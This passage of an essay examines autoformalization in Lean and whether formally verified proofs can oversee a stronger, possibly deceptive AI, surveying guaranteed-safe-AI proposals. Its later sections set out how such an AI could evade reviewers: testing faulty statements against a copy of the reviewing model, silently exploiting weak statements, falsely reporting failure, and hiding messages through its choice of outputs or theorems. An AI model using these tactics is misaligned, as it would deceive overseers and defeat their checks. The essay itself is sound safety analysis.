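Back-translation can't catch the mistake in (B), because (B) is a word-for-word translation of a sentence that is itself slightly wrong. Meek and colleagues used a judge that checks separately whether the back-translation implies the original and whether the original implies the back-translation. (B) would pass both checks.

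Consequence tests miss (C) for the same reason that plain equivalence accepts too much. The theorem should imply, for example, that every continuous function on the numbers from 0 to 1 attains its maximum. Mathlib already contains the extreme value theorem, so a prover can derive this claim from (C) without using (C) at all. The same claim with the endpoints 0 and 1 left out should not follow from the theorem, and it doesn't follow from (C) either, because it is false.

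*The Faithfulness Gap* defines a candidate as faithful if it is provably equivalent to what competent mathematicians would accept. By that definition, (C) is faithful, although the paper rightly presents it as an error. The method can flag statements like (C) when its prover runs out of time before finding the shortcut, but it would do so less often with a better prover. Restricting the steps the prover may use, as SemantEq does, would solve this problem.

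Using both methods would catch (B) and (C). Neither would help if the model that wrote the probes had misread the theorem.

### When translator and judge make the same mistake

Buzzard's line about Fermat's Last Theorem is faulty because Lean's natural numbers include 0. Suppose a model translates it back into English as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*." A judge that starts the natural numbers at 1, as the translator did, will miss the error.

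A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Across all the systems Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all but 17 of them. Much of this agreement is expected, since most of those translations were probably faithful. But Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as independent confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors.

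Independent formalizations can help more. Two people or models translate the same theorem separately, and a method like BEq compares the results. If the versions differ in meaning, at least one is wrong or the text is ambiguous. However, BEq may fail to match two versions only because its search for a proof of equivalence wasn't good enough. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, BEq matched 113 and left the other 70 undecided.

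Agreement between translators is strong evidence only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose two translators each get 10% of statements wrong, and when both are wrong, they make the same mistake one time in five. If their versions agree, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.25%. If 5% of the texts also contain something that misleads every translator in the same way, such as a typo, that chance rises to about 6%, and adding a third translator wouldn't lower it.

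It would help if the translators worked from different sources. For Erdős Problem 918, any number of careful translators could have agreed on the wrong condition if they all used the 1969 paper, but one who used the 1968 paper would have disagreed.

### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical texts. Their proof uses the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which ranks families of yes-or-no questions about whole numbers by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in them.

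The bottom level contains questions that a program can always settle by calculation, such as whether a given number is prime. The first level adds questions such as "is there a number with this property?", where a program can test each number in turn. The program will find such a number if there is one, but otherwise it may search forever. The halting problem, whether a given computer program ever stops, is on this level. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in all cases. The second level adds questions such as "is there an *n* such that, for all *x*, this property holds?" Even a machine that could answer every halting question couldn't answer all of these. Each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" gives harder questions, and there is no highest level.

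Their example is an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of polynomials. For one polynomial, *p*, the textbook's author defines *m* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *xₖ*) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*m* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. This identity holds for every number, but *r* exists only if *m* does.

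It can be hard to tell whether *m* exists. For the equation *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃² = *n*, the smallest *n* with no solution is 7, so *r* is 1/8. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770 that with four squares instead of three, every natural number has a solution. In that case *m* does not exist, and the remark about *r* does not refer to anything.

For any computer program, one can write a polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. So *m* exists exactly when some input makes the program run forever. Whether *m* exists is a second-level question, and no program can answer it for every polynomial on the list. Bastounis and colleagues construct similar examples at every higher level by adding more variables, with "for all" and "there is" alternating.

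They summarize the result by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem at a finite level of the hierarchy. They assume a translator that always returns either a faithful translation or a verdict that none exists.

The example also shows how a system that accepts whatever compiles can miss a case where the textbook's definition fails. If the equation is *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *n*, every *n* has the solution (*n*, 0), so *m* doesn't exist. But Lean's `sInf`, which normally gives the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 for the empty set. A translation that uses it gets *m* = 0 and *r* = 1, and the identity compiles.

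### What it means for ordinary statements

The theorem concerns an infinite list of texts and doesn't show that ordinary statements are hard to translate. A program that can't handle the whole list could still handle every text that a mathematician is likely to write. An author who defines "the smallest *n* such that…" usually proves that such an *n* exists, or its existence is easy to see. Similarly, no program can decide every question in arithmetic, but AI provers have settled many difficult ones.

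The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that sometimes replies "I can't tell". Bastounis and colleagues accept this, and write that an AI must admit that there are many cases it can't resolve. The theorem doesn't settle whether a useful translator could be right every time it does answer.

The result also depends on treating the passage as untranslatable when *m* doesn't exist. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that a sentence about "the" so-and-so includes the claim that there is one. Read this way, the passage has a Lean translation whether or not *m* exists. If `B n` means that the equation has no solution for *n*, it could be:

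```
∃ n : ℕ, IsLeast {m | B m} n ∧
  (1/(n+1 : ℚ) + 1)^2 = (1/(n+1 : ℚ))^2 + 2*(1/(n+1 : ℚ)) + 1
```

In words, there is a smallest such number, and the identity holds for it. If there is no such number, the statement is false and has no proof. The translator doesn't have to know whether the number exists, just as one can state the Goldbach conjecture in Lean without knowing whether it is true. Showing that it exists becomes the prover's job, and Lean can check the prover's work. This translation makes the assumption that *m* exists explicit, although one could object that the textbook only assumes this and doesn't assert it.

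The theorem gives no reason to trust people over machines either. Unless human reasoning can do things that no computer can, expert reviewers face the same limit. They can still judge whether most statements are faithful in minutes, because they only have to understand the particular text they are reviewing.

### What the author meant

Most of the ambiguities that have caused trouble in practice are instead about which meaning the author intended. When Erdős asked whether a set has "positive density", each reading of the phrase was well defined, but no calculation about the sets could show which one he meant, even with the answers to every question in the hierarchy.

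A program needs something to compare the formal statement with, and an author's intention isn't a formal object it can be given. *The Faithfulness Gap* acknowledges this by defining the meaning of an English theorem as a probability distribution over the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept. Nobody writes that distribution down, and the probes are a model's guess at what it contains.

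Such guesses can be very good, because mathematicians mostly follow shared conventions and models are trained on a great deal of their work. But when AlphaProof Nexus solved Ben Green's question for real-valued functions, people learned only from Green himself that he had meant complex-valued functions.

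## Is it enough to accept only proved outputs from a stronger AI?

People who supervise an AI more capable than themselves may be unable to tell whether it shares their goals or is deceiving them. Some researchers propose using such an AI's output only when it comes with a proof that a simple program can check. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the AI's motives would matter much less.

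AI-generated mathematics is the closest thing so far to a large trial of this proposal. Results have been good when people fixed a short statement in advance, and less good when the AI or its developer supplied the statement as well as the proof. But we can learn little from them about an AI that is trying to mislead its reviewers, which is the case the proposal is meant for.

### From a sealed box to guaranteed safe AI

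Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, presents a version of the idea as an imaginary conversation. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm, even from a sealed chamber on the Moon. Alice eventually proposes that the AI output only proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but says the system is now useless, because researchers in his field rarely know exactly which theorem they need.

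*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the idea to software and machines. An AI would write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and secure hardware would run only programs with such a proof. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI. The AI could write the program and the proof but not the checker, which can be tiny. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath.

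They also argue that this is the only way to control a very capable AI safely, because a system without a safety proof must have a flaw that such an AI could find. For a machine with finitely many states, this is right in principle, since one could check every state. But the resulting proof could be too long for any computer, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

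The idea has since gained more supporters. *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* calls proposals of this kind "scalable formal oversight", a term that Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sums up the division of labour as "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, wants to forbid AI agents from taking any action until software has verified that the action is safe. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the British research agency is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware.

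All of these proposals depend on roughly the same four premises:

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The formal statement means what people think it means.
3. Someone can confirm this without relying on the AI.
4. People can state what they need formally.

### Is the checker sound?

Lean's record on the first premise is good but not perfect. Developers have fixed the kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and users can now run additional kernels.

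But that case was easy to catch, because Ramana Kumar published the false proof openly and it contradicted a conjecture that most mathematicians believe. Someone who wanted to deceive people would do better to "prove" something those people already expect to be true, since they would have less reason to look for a bug.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether an AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. Max wins if a flawed proof passes Comparator and goes undetected for at least 48 hours despite attention from experienced Lean users. The flaw can be a software bug or a subtle mistake in the statement. Both men expect AI systems to try to cheat. Max worries that training a model against Lean will teach it to exploit Lean, and that a model able to get past both the kernel and its monitors could probably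 fool people too.

Thomas is relying on the community to notice exploits. A proof that passes Comparator also exists as a plain data file, which experts can inspect in many ways without running the AI's code, and an exploit that gets past one test is likely to fail another. This argument is good for software bugs but much weaker for faulty statements, which look normal under every such test. Thomas admits that he has hardly analysed such statements.

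### How much would people have to read?

Statements are usually far shorter than proofs, which is the best argument that people can check what a stronger AI has proved. In the classification of finite simple groups, for example, there are about 7,700 lines of proof for every line of definitions that matters. People also don't have to reread the theorem each time its proof changes. Hales reports that Math Inc.'s proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning, and a tool like Comparator can confirm that such changes do not alter the statement.

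People also find and repair faults, such as the unproved assumption in the unit-distance formalization and the many misformalizations in *Formal Conjectures*.

But every new definition adds to what people have to read, as with the sporadic groups and the Hodge conjecture. Formally defining "harm" would be more like stating the Hodge conjecture than stating Fermat's Last Theorem, because no trusted library contains the concepts it needs.

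*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes the same difficulty in software. To prove that a program controls a nuclear reactor safely, one might have to describe the compiler, the chip and the reactor's physics in the formal statement, and reviewing that description could be as hard as reviewing the program. Leaving those details unspecified gives a stronger theorem, but the program may be safe only under specific assumptions about the hardware or the reactor.

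Hales also mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into code. Its founder, Jared Lichtman, asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. If the share of definitions were the same as in the classification, a trillion lines would contain about 130 million lines of definitions. An expert reading 100 lines an hour would need 1.3 million hours to read them. This estimate may be too low, because a general library probably has a larger share of definitions than one enormous proof.

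Most people who use a theorem will never read its definitions. Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority." That authority includes the people who read the formal statement as well as Lean, so it matters whether anyone has read it.

### Can people check a statement without AI?

Reviewers now use AI. Language models caught mistakes that the team formalizing theorems from the *Annals* had missed in its own review and would otherwise have released.

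This doesn't necessarily defeat the proposal, because people can check a mistake that an AI reports. If a model reports that a bound fails at ℓ = 1, a person can substitute ℓ = 1 and see. People can therefore use an untrusted AI to look for mistakes, but a report of no mistakes gives them nothing comparable to check, so they can't treat it as evidence that there are none.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI in this way, for example to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, also favours AI assistance but warns against fully automating the world model, since an AI secretly pursuing its own goals could corrupt it (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). Ammann wants people to be able to audit the finished model.

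Dalrymple and colleagues also propose training an AI to translate mathematics. The system would treat a formal statement as a correct translation if it has a proof and is as useful as the original for proving other theorems. A proof alone is poor evidence, because mistakes often make a statement easier to prove. Usefulness is a better test, and the version of the extreme value theorem with its quantifiers in the wrong order would fail it because nothing of interest follows from it. But a slightly weak definition might pass if the other theorems never involve the cases it leaves out.

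### Who writes the statement?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing a specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. They put comprehensive hand-written specifications above those that an AI assembles from parts audited by people. Hand-written specifications for a few limited properties rank below both.

One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* already writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes will hopefully be random and not the result of manipulation.

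| Source of the statement | Example from mathematics | What people have to check | What a deceptive AI could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, before the proof search | Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis | Their own mistakes | Exploit a mistake without mentioning it |
| An AI draft that people review before the search | 18 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* | Every line of the draft and its new definitions | Plant a mistake that reviewers are likely to miss |
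| The AI, together with the proof | An AI-written paper with its own theorem and definitions | Every line, after seeing an attractive result | Plant a mistake, and choose which theorem people see |

The last arrangement has caused problems even without any sign of deception, as with the papers in OpenAI's October release whose Lean code didn't state the main result. A trusted statement prevents this kind of mismatch.

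But fixing the statement in advance limits what the AI can contribute. In the Arbital conversation, Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, such as one about how an AI could build successors that keep its goals. Bob objects that the AI could then hide a dangerous trick in the design, because choosing the theorem gives it many more ways to influence what people build.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says of one of his own theorems that the hard part was sensing that a theorem of that sort should exist and finding the right definitions for it, not working out the proof or the exact statement. If people insist on supplying the definitions themselves, they give up the AI's help with the part of the work where they may need it most.

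Alice's example of a useful question was whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and AI has now answered it. Mathlib could supply the formal statement because mathematicians had known for more than a century what they wanted to prove. People working on AI safety have no list of theorems that, if proved, would make a powerful AI safe.

### When the mistakes aren't accidents

Auditors have measured error rates for systems and people that were, as far as anyone knows, trying to get the statement right, so we can't infer from those rates how often a deceptive AI would get a faulty statement accepted. Suppose a reviewing model misses 5% of accidental mistakes. A deceptive AI could write 100 different faulty statements, test them on a copy of that model and submit one that passes. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

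Other reassuring evidence from mathematics also depends on the AI's motives:

- The work that went into Axiom's proof suggests that its theorem isn't trivial. But a deceptive AI could write a long and difficult-looking proof of an easy theorem.
- Provers such as AlphaProof expose many flawed statements. But if the only AI strong enough to find a flaw is the one people don't trust, it could find the flaw and report failure.
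- Reviewers have found and repaired many mistakes, but nobody seems to have been trying to hide those mistakes from them.

The experiments on gaming with logic puzzles don't fill this gap, because the models had little to gain from cheating.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the AI's motives, because it is purely logical. Axiom's proof, for example, rules out a missing group. Comparator's verdict doesn't depend on motives either, provided that the software has no exploitable bug.

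A human-written statement gives partial protection. The AI can't add mistakes to it, but it can look for mistakes that people have already made. For example, if a statement is weaker than intended, a deceptive AI could prove it and not mention the difference. The risk grows with the number of statements, because the AI needs only one suitable mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to reduce the risk by training a specialized prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would have little information about the outside world. But most of the systems behind the major results of 2026 are general-purpose models, trained on a great deal of text about people. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said that its programme on guaranteed safe AI stopped looking for a team to develop the necessary machine learning because it expected ordinary frontier models to have many of the needed capabilities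 soon. Using general-purpose models saves money but gives up the protection of a prover that has no information about its reviewers.

### What else can an output carry?

A valid proof of a faithfully stated theorem can still affect people in ways the theorem doesn't cover. In Alice's final design, nobody sees the proof, and the outside world receives only a 0 or a 1. With the mathematical releases, people download and run millions of lines of AI-written code, and mathematicians hope to learn from the ideas in the proofs, so these releases don't test her design.

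Ammann points out that an AI might hide a message or a dangerous feature in an output that still meets the specification. She proposes also requiring a proof that no other output meets it. The AI can then only give the single correct answer or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

For example, suppose the task is to sort the list 3, 1, 2, and the specification requires the same numbers in increasing order. The only correct output is 1, 2, 3. If the specification requires only increasing order, the empty list and countless others also qualify, so no valid proof of uniqueness exists. Requiring uniqueness can therefore expose a specification that is too weak, but not a wrong one that has exactly one solution, such as "the output is the empty list".

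The requirement is also too strict for many tasks. If people ask for a sorting program instead of a sorted list, many different programs are correct. For such cases, Ammann suggests limiting the AI's freedom instead of removing it entirely. Even with fixed theorems, the AI could send a signal by choosing which ones to prove. With a list of 100 provable theorems, it could send up to 100 bits, enough for about 12 letters of ordinary computer text.

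### Can people state what they need?

Mathematics is the easiest domain for the fourth premise, because a theorem about whole numbers or groups needs no model of the physical world. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that a proof about software rules out a mismatch between the program and its specification, but the specification can still misdescribe the world.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives the example of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land safely. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

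Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong and want the guarantee to reflect this. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

Ammann replies to Dickson that a model can be cautious without being exact. It might give only an upper limit, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Monitors could also compare the model with what happens and switch to a safer backup system if the two diverge.

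Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the proposal "vaporware" and argued that monitoring would be pointless if one believed there was a guarantee. The argument about monitoring goes too far. The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to keep testing the model. His objection about the world model is stronger, and better provers would not resolve it.

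The dispute over machines that make DNA shows how much depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety, and Hatfield-Dodds answered that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro then explained that they had meant something much simpler, a check that the sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board. A computer can easily verify this, but the board must make all the difficult judgements, and the machine would refuse any harmless sequence that the board hadn't reviewed.

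Dalrymple and colleagues describe a machine that provably can't make any pathogen on a given list. This specification is easy to check too, but it allows any dangerous DNA sequence that isn't on the list. Ammann proposes ruling out sequences whose proteins could help a virus enter human cells. That is closer to what people want, but it would exclude some useful gene therapies, and Dickson points out that DNA can also cause harm without a virus. A flawless proof could show that a machine follows any one of these rules, but none of them is equivalent to "safe for humans".

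For many systems, nobody has a precise specification. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by the formal-methods company Galois, describes several years of work on a formal specification of PDF. PDF readers try to open faulty files, and each repairs them a little differently, so the team couldn't say whether most documents in a large collection were good or bad. The specification they wrote matched neither what existing readers do nor what the team thought readers should do. Galois expects verified compilers and operating-system kernels to follow quickly once proofs are easy to produce, but it expects progress to stall after that because even Claude can't tell people what they should want a system to do.

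Ammann agrees that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on how individual people behave. She thinks it could still secure power grids, computer networks and other critical infrastructure, which would make the world more resilient to a hostile AI. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise start with modest goals, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

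These are valuable goals, and AI that can write millions of lines of proof makes them much more realistic than they were in 2023. Whether the proposal could also govern most uses of a stronger AI depends on how many of those uses people can specify. One commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people limited such AIs to tasks where they could verify that an answer is both correct and unique. We can't estimate that fraction from the mathematical record, because it consists of problems that people had already learned to state.
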